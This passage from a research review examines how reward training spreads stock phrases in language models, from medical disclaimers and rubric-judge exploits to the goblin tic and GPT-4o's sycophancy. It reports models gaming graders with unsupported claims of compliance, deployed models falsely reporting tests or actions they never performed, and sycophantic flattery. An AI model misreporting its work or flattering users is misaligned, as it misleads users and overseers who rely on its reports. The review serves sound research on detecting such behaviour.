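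The judges also rated safety without the rubric, and were told to reserve the top rating for answers with appropriate caveats and no harmful guidance. This rating fell from 5.76 to 5.61, even though the answers met more than twice as many disclaimer criteria. On HealthBench questions, the share of disclaimer criteria met rose from 45.4% to 56.2%, but the safety rating barely changed, from 5.11 to 5.14. The extra disclaimers may have been poorly chosen, or they may have helped while the new false claims did harm, but these averages don't show which.

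The higher scores do not show that the model simply pasted in a stock warning. Mahmoud and colleagues write that a policy can satisfy safety criteria by "appending boilerplate disclaimers", but they offer this as a plausible route to higher scores and do not count such disclaimers. Some of the gain could come from useful advice, such as naming the symptoms that need urgent care. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) repeats the remark under the heading of safety exploitation and cites the same study, but adds no evidence, so the claim remains an inference. Deleting the generic disclaimers from the trained model's answers and grading them again would show how many points those sentences earn.

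The survey is also unreliable on *Constitutional AI*. Shan and Shao write that over-optimization in that work led the policy to refuse all potentially sensitive queries. But Bai and colleagues report that the models trained with their method were virtually never evasive, and that the earlier models, trained on human judgments of harmlessness, were the ones that tended to refuse.

### The decline of "I am not a doctor"

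Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, found that newer chat models use disclaimers less often than older ones, which suggests that reward training does not always add them. They collected 500 medical questions that people commonly search for online, 100 in each of five areas, and put each question three times to models released between 2022 and 2025. They searched the answers for statements that the model was not a medical professional or could not replace one.

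| Release year of the models | Answers with a statement of limits | Range of rates reported for single models |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% | one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| 2023 | 12.4% | 6% (Grok Beta) to 16.5% (GPT-4) |
| 2024 | 7.5% | 2.5% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 57.2% (Gemini 1.5 Flash) |
| 2025 | 0.97% | 0% (GPT-4.5 and Grok 3) to 2.1% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |

The starting figure comes from a single model, and the later averages depend on which models the researchers included. The fall was not steady across developers, since Gemini 1.5 Flash used these statements in 2024 more than twice as often as GPT-3.5 Turbo had. But every 2025 model's rate was close to zero, and Google's rate fell from 57.2% to 2.1% between two versions of Flash.

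Sharma and colleagues also tested models on 1,500 medical images and report that disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't match the rates they give for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers to 26.9% of its answers about mammograms, 68.8% about chest X-rays and 26.0% about skin. Even if the other three models had added none, the average would be about 10%. The figure for medical questions, 0.97%, does match the average of the four models' rates.

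Even when disclaimers were common, models did not add them more often to answers about riskier questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo added one to 80.7% of its answers about mental health, but to only 13.7% of those about emergencies and 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions, where a mistake can be serious. The models did somewhat better on images. GPT-4 Turbo added a disclaimer to 34% of its answers about mammograms overall, and to 52% when the mammogram was highly suspicious for cancer.

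A disclaimer such as "I am not a doctor" could still be useful if models added it more often to answers that were likely to do harm. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested this on ten invented cases. For DeepSeek R1, the share of answers with a disclaimer had almost no linear relation to the share that were potentially harmful. Ten cases is a small sample, but it suggests that the disclaimer gave users little help in judging which answers to distrust.

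Sharma and colleagues can't say why the disclaimers declined, because developers don't publish the details of their training. In the image tests, models with more accurate diagnoses used fewer disclaimers. Developers may have thought better models needed fewer warnings, or accuracy and disclaimer use may only have changed over the same period. The researchers tested the models through programming interfaces, so the results may not match what people see in a chat app.

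### Referrals that appear almost everywhere

Sharma and colleagues explicitly excluded advice to consult a physician from their count. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) counted both referrals and statements of limits. It tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 in July 2025 on 227 questions from real patients. Of the 908 answers, 97% advised seeing a medical professional, and fewer than 1% contained neither a referral nor a statement of limits.

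Grok 3 appears in both studies. It never stated its limits when answering the 500 medical questions, yet 89% of its answers to the patients told them outright to see a professional, in some cases urgently. The studies used different questions and definitions. Reis and colleagues kept only questions from people who had undiagnosed symptoms and had not yet seen anyone in person, and a referral is often right for such people. Still, the results show that a model can omit "I am not a doctor" and refer nearly everyone to one. Neither study tracked referrals over time, so it is unknown whether they have become more or less common since 2022.

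Many of these referrals fit the definition of a stock phrase. A doctor and a psychologist rated the urgency of each question, and for the 77 least urgent they considered online advice sufficient at first. The four models gave 308 answers to those questions. Only 30 answers in the whole study lacked a referral, so at least 278 of these 308 (90%) contained one, and a patient who reads "see a doctor" learns almost nothing about how serious the problem is.

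The strength of the advice is much more informative. The models told patients to get help urgently in 213 answers, and only 15 of these (7%) were to the least urgent questions, which made up 34% of all questions. Another 135 answers had no explicit referral, or one that applied only if symptoms persisted or got worse, and only four of these were to the most urgent questions. Counting disclaimers would hide this pattern, because "go to the emergency department now" and "see a doctor if it hasn't cleared up in two weeks" would each count as one disclaimer.

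GPT-4o graded all the answers, including its own, which could have biased the grades. On a sample of 240 answers, its agreement with two doctors was moderate to substantial, and generally a little lower than the doctors' agreement with each other. These differences hardly affect the main result, because it is easier to judge whether an answer contains any referral than how strong the referral is.

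Newer models still include some disclaimers. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of questions about low back pain, found health disclaimers in 82.8% of 250 answers to written questions. ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek included one every time. When the questions involved images, only 28% of 50 answers had a disclaimer, and ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never included one. Sharma and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with disclaimers generally more common in answers about images than in answers to written questions. A model's overall rate of disclaimers is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also report the task and what they counted as a disclaimer.

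### Whether the warnings work

Unlike praise, disclaimers may protect people. Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021) tested this in *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, using medical problems known to draw harmful recommendations from voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa. Participants asked an assistant about these problems, and a random selection of its replies included a warning not to act on the advice before talking to a physician. Reis and colleagues write that people who heard the warning were significantly more likely to contact a health professional, but they also cite later work suggesting that disclaimers alone may have little effect on what users think or do.

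Participants in such an experiment hear the warning once or a few times. If nearly every health answer ends with the same advice, users may learn to skip it, even when it matters. This is a conjecture, but it is one reason to prefer a referral that names the symptoms to watch for. Reis and colleagues also raise the concern that cautious referrals could send people to doctors unnecessarily and strain health services. They still consider a general disclaimer or referral the minimum standard for a medical answer, and Sharma and colleagues want one in every answer. A physician who shares that view and writes rubrics will reward disclaimers even in answers that don't need them.

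### What the decline says about training

Preference training doesn't always add disclaimers. The phrase "I am not a doctor" had nearly disappeared from the models released in 2025, though they had gone through such training too. Preference training can remove a phrase as easily as it can add one. Under the formula for the optimal policy with β = 0.1, a reward penalty of just 0.36 for the phrase would cut its rate from 26.3% to 0.97%. Removing the phrase from the fine-tuning examples could have a similar effect, and the published rates can't show which method developers used, if either.

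The decline also doesn't show that raters dislike disclaimers. None of these studies had people compare the same answer with and without one, and none tested an ordinary reward model on such pairs. The clearest evidence of a reward for disclaimers comes from the rubrics, which reflect the preferences of whoever wrote the criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues compared one model before and after training on such criteria, and the trained model met far more of those that asked for disclaimers. Developers can also write criteria that discourage disclaimers, as Anthropic's researchers did in 2022 with their principle against preachy answers.

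## Claims that the answer has been checked

"I ran all 12 tests and they passed" can be the most useful sentence in an answer about computer code, because it helps the user judge how far to trust the rest. It is useful only if it is true, and it is false if the model never ran the tests or if some of them failed. A bare assertion, such as "This code is correct and meets all your requirements", does not claim that the model checked anything.

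A model's report that it checked an answer can be true or false whether or not the answer is right. Untested code can work, and code that passes 12 tests can still fail in a way they didn't cover. A grader needs a record of what the model did, such as a log of the programs it ran, to expose a false report. To assess a bare assertion that the answer is correct, the grader only has to examine the answer, though this may take time and expertise.

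### Why graders credit work they cannot see

Without the log, a grader sees the same words in a true report and a false one, and giving both some credit can be reasonable. Imagine a model that checks 40% of its answers. Its checked answers are right 95% of the time and its unchecked answers 70% of the time, which makes 80% overall. It always reports a check that it made, but it may also report checks that it didn't make:

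| Unchecked answers with a false report | All answers with a report | Answers with a report that are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 95% |
| Half | 70% | 84% |
| All | 100% | 80% |

If a model never falsely reports having checked an answer, its report is strong evidence that the answer is right. A grader that learned to credit these honest reports would keep crediting reports after the model started adding one to every answer, when they are no longer evidence that the answer is right. Training on that grader's scores favors false reports because a report takes ten words, while a real check may take more work than the answer. Bare assertions can earn credit in the same way if careful writers make them more often than careless ones.

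LLM judges also give credit for content that an answer lacks. Among the wrongly given credits that Mahmoud and colleagues examined, 34.6% came from treating absent or unstated content as present. The judges' errors also favored the model being trained. In 19.8% of its decisions on science questions, GPT-4o-mini gave credit that most of the stronger judges denied, and in 4.4% it withheld credit that most of them gave. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, the figures were 31.0% and 1.5%. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test claims of verification, but a judge that already credits missing content is probably easy to mislead with a sentence saying that the content is there.

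### Two ways to prepare a model for rubric training

*OPD Before RL* has the most detailed measurements of such claims. Wang and colleagues compared two ways of preparing a small model, the student, for reinforcement learning with a rubric. Both use a larger model, the teacher, which sees the question and its rubric, while the student sees only the question.

In supervised fine-tuning, the teacher writes complete answers and the student learns to reproduce them. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer. At each point, the teacher reads what the student has written so far and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training then moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's by minimizing

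Σ KL( teacher's probabilities given the question, the rubric and the text so far ‖ student's probabilities given the question and the text so far )

where the sum runs over all positions in the answer. If the student has written "When water gets warmer, its pH", a teacher that has read the rubric might give "falls" a high probability, and the student would learn to do the same. "On-policy" means that the training text comes from the student's own current behavior.

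After either preparation, the student went through reinforcement learning with Qwen3-32B as the judge. It wrote eight answers to each question, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. The evidence on claims of having checked comes from RubricHub Science, a collection of science questions with weighted criteria. Wang and colleagues used 28,918 of these questions for training.

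After 600 steps, Wang and colleagues searched the students' answers for phrases that mentioned the rubric or described the answer as correct, well structured, long enough or compliant. The same judge then regraded the flagged answers, with new instructions not to give credit for such claims alone and to quote supporting text for every criterion about content. They removed the credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading or merely asked for an answer.

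| Preparation | Answers flagged for claims | Original score | Score after regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| On-policy distillation | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

The judge's new verdicts caused nearly all of the fine-tuned student's drop in score, lowering its average to 0.422 before anyone checked the quotations. Only the flagged answers could lose credit, so the drop works out to an average of 0.57 for each of them. Even if they had all originally earned full marks, they would have averaged only 0.43 after regrading.

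One question asked for a derivation in statistical physics about particles that must stay a minimum distance apart. The Boltzmann distribution gives each arrangement the probability exp(−E/kT)/Z, where E is the arrangement's energy, T is the temperature, k is a constant, and Z, the partition function, is the sum of exp(−E/kT) over all permitted arrangements. The distilled student wrote out this sum, restricted it to arrangements with enough space between neighbors, and gave the formula for the probability. The judge scored its answer 0.648.

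The fine-tuned student's answer earned 1.000 for claiming to contain a derivation. It said that the count of arrangements "is first presented", followed by the partition function and the final distribution. It also called its argument factual and claimed to be at least 7,000 words long and to meet the rubric criteria. The claim about length was almost certainly false, because the judge could read at most 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, including the question.

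These are unsupported claims about the answer's own contents, so the judge could tell they were false by reading it. The experiment therefore does not show how judges treat a claim like "I ran the tests", which they can't refute by reading the answer. It does suggest that they may readily accept such a claim, since they accepted claims that the answer itself contradicted.

High scores for empty answers also make it hard for a policy to recover. If the two answers about particles had been in the same group, the real derivation would have scored below the empty one, and training would have made the derivation less likely. By step 600, all eight of the fine-tuned student's answers received full credit in 41.2% of groups. In those groups, the rubric score did not favor answers with content, although other parts of the reward, such as a penalty for excessive length, could still differ.

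### How much the regrading establishes

The distilled student's steady score is weaker evidence than it looks. The judge regraded only the flagged answers, which were 1.7% of the total, so the average could not have fallen by much more than 0.017. It fell by 0.005, or about 0.3 per flagged answer. If the distilled student's answers inflated the judge's scores in a way the phrase search didn't cover, the regrading would have missed it.

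The new instructions may also have made the judge stricter in general. A judge that has to quote a supporting passage for every criterion could miss a valid passage, and this may account for some of the 0.57. Regrading a sample of unflagged answers the same way would have measured this effect.

Wang and colleagues had a different judge, GPT-4o-mini, grade every answer to a separate set of test questions. They gave it similar instructions to ignore unsupported claims. Its scores for all the models they tested are below. HealthBench contains medical conversations, and ResearchQA contains questions about scientific research.

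| Questions | Student | Reinforcement learning only | After fine-tuning | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricHub Science | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.620 | 0.682 | 0.735 |
| RubricHub Science | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.651 | 0.815 | 0.829 |
| HealthBench | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.567 | 0.612 | 0.632 |
| HealthBench | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.583 | 0.607 | 0.673 |
| HealthBench | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.602 | 0.526 | 0.634 |
| ResearchQA | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.667 | 0.743 | 0.776 |
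| ResearchQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.672 | 0.721 | 0.797 |

Distillation led every time, but on the science questions its lead over fine-tuning was only 0.053 for the smaller student and 0.014 for the larger, compared with 0.485 in the regrading by Qwen3-32B. One possible reason is that the instructions allowed GPT-4o-mini to withdraw credit only when it was highly confident that an answer had substituted claims for content. GPT-4o-mini was also a lenient judge of science answers in the tests by Mahmoud and colleagues. Another possible reason is that the table uses versions of the fine-tuned student from before the claims took over its answers. Wang and colleagues don't state which training steps the table covers.

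Some of distillation's advantage is probably unrelated to claims. Fine-tuning made the students' wording less varied, and long fine-tuning often reduced what they later gained from reinforcement learning. The lack of variety can't be the whole explanation either. When the teacher sampled its fine-tuning answers more randomly, the student's wording became more varied, but its reward didn't improve. After 200 steps it was 0.709, compared with 0.711 with the original sampling and 0.776 for a distilled student.

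The student models were all small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and one judge provided all the rewards. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a judge better at detecting unsupported claims might have reinforced different behavior. The 75.2% figure therefore comes from one training run with a judge that readily rewarded unsupported claims, and other models may make such claims much less often.

### Where the claims came from

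The teacher's instructions are a likely source of the claims. They were to maximize its rubric score without mentioning the rubric, points or scoring. They did not forbid the teacher to call its own answer complete or correct, which could raise its score with a grader.

Wang and colleagues propose that the student copied such claims from the teacher, and that reinforcement learning strengthened them because the judge accepted them. The fine-tuned student referred to "the rubric criteria", although it was never given a rubric. Either some of the teacher's answers broke the rule against mentioning the rubric, or the student picked up the wording during reinforcement learning. A count of such claims in the teacher's answers would help decide between these explanations, but Wang and colleagues don't give one.

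They suggest that distillation passed on fewer claims of having checked because the student never had to reproduce any of the teacher's answers in full. This is plausible but incomplete, because if the teacher added such a claim at the end of 5% of answers, a student that matched its probabilities exactly would add one just as often. The phrase counts also leave out students that went straight to reinforcement learning, so they can't show whether fine-tuning introduced the claims or distillation prevented them.

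A further run provides indirect evidence. The teacher was instructed to write a complete answer using the rubric, with no mention of maximizing a score. During reinforcement learning, the student began to write outlines instead of answers. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation (reorganizing files to speed up older disks), it told the reader to "provide a quantitative example" of wear and to discuss the effects on performance. It did neither itself, and the judge gave it 30 points out of 30.

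By step 896, 42.6% of answers contained at least five bullet points that began with an instruction such as "Discuss" or "Provide". This count can include legitimate advice, but when the judge had to look for the requested content, the average score fell from 0.677 to 0.362. Changing the teacher's instructions therefore changed the trick, but the judge was still too lenient. This fits the idea that the fine-tuning examples influence which trick reinforcement learning finds, though each set of instructions was run only once, so the difference could be due to chance.

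### Self-evaluations addressed to the grader

In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, at Meta to follow complicated instructions. In early experiments, the model also added claims of compliance, such as "all instructions are followed" and "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" The researchers interpret these claims as attempts to mislead the judge into giving an undeserved reward.

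In the final version of this training, an answer earned a reward of 1 if the judge found that it met every criterion, and 0 otherwise. Under this rule, a slightly more lenient judge can raise the average reward considerably. If an answer has seven criteria and the judge passes it on each with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, it earns the reward 48% of the time. If a reassuring remark raises each probability to 95%, it earns the reward 70% of the time. If the reward were instead the share of criteria met, its average would rise only from 0.90 to 0.95. The policy trained with the all-or-nothing rule still did better in the final test, fully satisfying 58.1% of the rubrics, compared with 53.6% for a policy that received partial credit.

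One example from He and colleagues contains a false report of a check. The prompt asked for an invitation to a child's dragon-themed party and allowed only five exclamation points. A policy trained with an ordinary LLM judge generated an invitation with 14, then a statement that it contained five, then several rewrites. Anyone could disprove that statement by counting, but an LLM judge may not count reliably.

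He and colleagues took two measures against such text. First, they trained the judge on evaluations in which human experts had decided, criterion by criterion, whether an answer complied. This raised its agreement with experts from 0.515 to 0.728 on the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect. Second, they added two criteria to every rubric. One required the answer to be free of odd additions, such as a very verbose self-evaluation, and the other required it to be complete and not cut off at the end. Because the reward was all or nothing, an answer that failed either criterion received no reward, as did an answer with self-praise under the filter that Huang and colleagues built. Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi K2 model, also wrote a rule against answers that justify themselves.

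The new criteria had their clearest effect on a request for number jokes for a kindergarten class. Without the criteria, the policy's response included a note after every joke explaining how it met the requirements, a claim to have "made sure" of the rest, and then a revised version of the whole set. With the criteria, the response was one line of introduction and five jokes.

He and colleagues say that the criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they support this only with examples and don't report how often self-evaluation occurred with or without the criteria. Removing the claims doesn't guarantee that the answer complies. The policy trained with the improved judge made no statement about exclamation points in its party invitation, but it used ten, twice the permitted number.

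### Deployed models that report work they did not do

Models that people use for real work also make false reports. Transluce, an AI research organization, found that OpenAI's o3 claimed to have taken actions that it hadn't taken while working on tasks. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* suggests that training may have caused this. If o3 earned rewards for successfully using tools, such as a program for running code, and the grader sometimes mistook an invented use for a real one, o3 would soon have learned to invent more. Wang and colleagues propose the same mechanism for claims of compliance, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it against o3's training records.

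In a post, Halstead and Westover describe how o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, claimed to have carried out requests that were beyond its abilities. With some difficult requests, its written reasoning often showed an intention to deceive, which makes an innocent mistake less likely in those cases. Halstead and Westover hypothesize that the behavior could be a predictable result of deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written rules before they answer, and suggest experiments that could distinguish this from other explanations.

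More recent models still make false reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives examples of Mythos 5's shortcomings compared with human researchers. In one, the model said it had tested its work end to end when it had not. In another, it concluded from a test it never ran that it had found a security issue. It also reported that a software release was healthy without sufficiently verifying this. That last case falls between a true report and a false one, because a model can make some checks and still overstate what they established.

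OpenAI gives a similar example in its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6. The company simulated the model's deployment on internal work and found misaligned actions, including one in which GPT-5.6 Sol changed a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified. A false claim like this can do more harm in a draft than in a chat, because colleagues who read the draft may build on the equation without knowing that the claim came from a model.

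None of these cases shows that a grader rewarded false or overstated reports. The closest evidence is Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5's awareness of being graded increased during training and was lower in deployment. When researchers suppressed this awareness inside the model, it communicated differently in coding tasks, so grading may influence how it describes its work.

Imitation is another possible cause. People usually write "I ran the tests" after running them, so a model can learn to put that sentence at the end of a programming task without connecting it to its own actions. Some users of o3 have noticed it claiming to have spent a weekend reading. No user would believe this, so it looks more like copied human phrasing than an effective lie, but a grader given only the text might still reward the apparent effort. Developers could distinguish between these explanations by comparing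 reports with tool logs before and after reinforcement learning, and by training a second copy of the model with a judge that can read the logs.

### Whether people fall for the same claims

No published study appears to test whether human raters prefer an answer because it claims to have been checked. The closest evidence is the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, in which people trusted expressions of certainty only slightly more than plain statements. If claims of verification work the same way, adding "this is correct" to an answer that already sounds sure may barely increase trust in it. But "I ran all 12 tests" could be more persuasive than "I'm certain" because it gives a reason for confidence.

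Raters may also be easier to mislead when checking is laborious. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* found that people overlooked factual errors, especially in assertive answers. A claim that tests have already been run also gives a hurried rater an excuse not to run them. The experts who evaluated answers for He and colleagues had to judge each criterion separately and justify every decision, which probably made them harder to mislead than raters who only choose the better of two answers.

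Reward models trained on human choices may not favor these claims. The OpenAssistant reward model scored expressions of certainty well below plain statements, and it might also score "I have verified this answer" low. The measured effects of these claims come from LLM judges applying rubrics, where a claim that the answer meets the rubric closely resembles the question the judge has to answer.

A study of human raters would need right and wrong versions of each answer, since a claim of having checked does most harm when it makes people accept a mistake. Each version could appear with no claim, a bare assertion or a report of a check, and half the raters could also receive the log. If the report made raters accept more wrong answers only when they had no log, showing them the log would fix the problem. If it did so even when they had the log, they would be making the same mistake as the judge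 that gave full marks to a missing derivation.

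## How developers noticed the phrases spreading

Ending an answer with "I hope this helps!" becomes a fault only through repetition, so a developer can't spot the problem from a single answer. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, a 2026 review, identifying a verbal tic (a broader term for such habits) requires seeing it repeatedly in comparable contexts or within a long conversation.

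Reading a sample of answers is a poor way to make those observations. Suppose a phrase rises from 1% of answers to 2.75%. In 100 answers from the new model, a developer should find it about three times, but there is nearly a 25% chance of finding it once or not at all, which would look normal for the old model. In 10,000 answers, the count would rise from about 100 to about 275, far more than chance could explain, but a developer would only see this after thinking to count that phrase.

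Developers can't detect the spread of a phrase from the training score alone, because a reward model that favors the phrase gives higher scores as it spreads. In the usual pattern Lambert describes, the run looks healthy and the reward keeps climbing after results on separate evaluations have peaked and begun to fall. He also describes a check in which Anthropic researchers split their preference data in half, trained a preference model (another name for a reward model) on each half, then trained the policy against one and scored it with both. The second model shouldn't reward the policy for exploiting a quirk of the first. This check could still miss a stock phrase. If chosen answers throughout the data open with "Certainly!" more often than rejected ones, both halves contain the pattern and both models can learn it.

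### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented case of developers tracing a verbal tic to a reward. The case shows how a reward for one thing can spread wording that nobody intended, and how developers can find the source. The words were "goblin" and "gremlin", used in metaphors that don't praise the user, qualify a claim or end an answer politely, so the case is no evidence that any reward favors "Great question".

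After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for specific verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

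A few months later, users and OpenAI's staff noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4. This time the company looked at where the words occurred. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, and for the one called "Nerdy", OpenAI had instructed the model to be playful and to use playful language against pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest. OpenAI reasoned that a habit picked up from the internet would have been spread more evenly.

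The concentration alone doesn't show that a reward was responsible, since the instructions asked for playful language. But the words had become more common from one model to the next, which made OpenAI suspect its personality training. It used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

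That percentage is a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how large the bonus was. OpenAI also doesn't say how many datasets there were. If there were 21, 16 of them would make 76.2%, and a reward unaffected by the words would reach at least that percentage by chance about 1.3% of the time. With so few datasets, chance would be harder to rule out because OpenAI compared several rewards and picked the most striking one. The case against the Nerdy reward is convincing mainly because it fits the separate finding that the words clustered in Nerdy responses.

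The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet the model also mentioned goblins without them. OpenAI tracked both settings during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. If the rate under the Nerdy instructions went from 1% to 4%, for example, a rate of 0.02% elsewhere would go to about 0.08%. This can happen because an update that makes "goblin" more likely under one set of instructions changes weights that the model also uses under others. A second reward that favored the words in both settings could also produce the parallel rise, and only a training run without the Nerdy reward could rule that out.

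OpenAI then describes a loop:

1. A reward favors a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses the word more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. Developers use some of those answers as fine-tuning examples.
5. The next round of training therefore starts from a model that already uses the word more.

An invented example shows how the loop increases the word's frequency. Suppose that 0.1% of fine-tuning examples contain the word and that reinforcement learning triples the rate, to 0.3%. If half of the next model's examples are like the original ones and half are the first model's answers, 0.2% contain the word, and tripling gives 0.6%. The third model reaches about 1% in the same way. If the developers removed the reward after the first model, the second would still start at 0.2% and stay there, at twice the original rate.

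OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with other overused creatures, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. "Frog" looked suspicious too, but most of its uses turned out to be legitimate, so someone had to read the examples to interpret the counts. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. This fits the loop but doesn't prove it, because GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI had found the cause, and the old reward may have played a part. OpenAI resorted to instructing Codex not to mention such creatures.

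A rise in mentions of goblins is also easier to notice than a rise in polite phrases. Hardly any question calls for mentioning goblins, so even a small increase looks strange. "Great question" and "I hope this helps" are already common in human writing, so a model can use them twice as often without surprising anyone.

### An audit of "Great question"

The same method would work for a flattering opener, with one more step. A developer could take 1,000 prompts from a training run, each with eight answers that a reward model has scored from 0 to 1. Suppose that for 400 of the prompts, some answers open with "Great question!" and others don't. The developer would average the scores of the two groups separately within each prompt, then across the 400 prompts. Comparing within prompts matters because some questions may attract both praise and high scores. Finally, the developer would delete the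 opener from the answers that have it and score them again.

| Answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| With "Great question!" | 0.62 |
| The same answers after deleting it | 0.60 |
| Other answers to the same prompts | 0.55 |

Answers with the phrase score 0.07 higher than answers without it, but deleting the phrase lowers the score by only 0.02. The other 0.05 comes from other differences between the answers. Perhaps the policy tends to praise questions it can answer well.

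A developer who mistook the whole gap for the effect of the phrase would overestimate how much the phrase would spread and then overcorrect. At β = 0.1, under the formula for the optimal policy, a bonus of 0.02 multiplies the opener's odds by 1.2, which would raise it from 20% of answers to 23%. A bonus of 0.07 would double the odds and raise it to 33%. Subtracting 0.07 from the reward for every answer with the opener would turn a bonus of 0.02 into a penalty of 0.05 and push the policy away from some of its better answers.

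OpenAI's account of the goblins describes only the first comparison, which gives 0.07 here. Outputs with goblins may have been more playful in other ways, and the Nerdy reward was supposed to favor playfulness. Separating the effect of goblins from that of playfulness would require pairs of outputs that differ only in whether they use a goblin or an equally playful metaphor without a creature.

In a careful audit of the opener, the developer would also delete some other short, empty sentence to see whether any small cut lowers the score by 0.02. If training combines several rewards, the developer would need to audit each one separately, since one might add 0.05 for the phrase while another subtracts 0.03. These checks can't detect a reward for a phrase that nobody has thought to test.

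### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update to GPT-4o passed the company's checks, only for OpenAI to withdraw it within days. Besides giving stock praise, the updated model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI published no counts of particular phrases, so the episode is evidence of how a change in a model's manner gets through testing, and only indirect evidence about phrases such as "Great question".

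The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can also favor agreeable answers. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Lambert makes the stronger claim that the new signal overpowered the primary ones. OpenAI also saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

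An added reward doesn't have to be large to do this. Suppose an agreeable answer scores 0.2 lower than a candid one on the primary reward and 0.5 higher on user ratings. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the agreeable answer scores 0.06 lower overall. At 40%, it scores 0.08 higher, and training starts to encourage the behavior it previously discouraged. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI didn't publish its weights.

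Before the release, OpenAI ran evaluations on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test also seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured it, although OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

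OpenAI released the update because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Its A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. The update had learned to earn approval by training on the same kind of rating, so these ratings were unlikely to expose the fault. The testers' unease was a more independent check, but it wasn't quantified. OpenAI has since promised to block releases because of such impressions, even when the measurements look good.

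The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Users made the problem clear in about two days, whereas the goblins took several months to explain. One reason may be that praise for a bad decision can look wrong in a single conversation, but a polite opener never does.

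### Looking inside the preference model

Developers can also search for favored wording without choosing the phrases first, by examining what goes on inside a preference model. At each token, a layer of the model represents the text so far as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which are hard to interpret one by one. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Each feature ideally corresponds to something a person can recognize, such as an apology or a web address. In the form that *SteerRM* (2026) gives, training the autoencoder means minimizing

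‖h − Dec(f)‖² + λ · ‖f‖₁

where h is the list of activations, f contains the strengths of the features, and Dec(f) is the list rebuilt from them. The first term punishes inaccurate rebuilding. The second, whose weight is λ, punishes the use of many features at once.

In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Riggs and Brinkmann applied this method to an open preference model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on Anthropic's public collection of human choices between answers. They trained autoencoders with 32,000 features each on six of the model's layers. Removing every feature in turn and measuring the change in reward would have taken too long, so they used a quick approximation to pick 300 promising features and then removed those one at a time.

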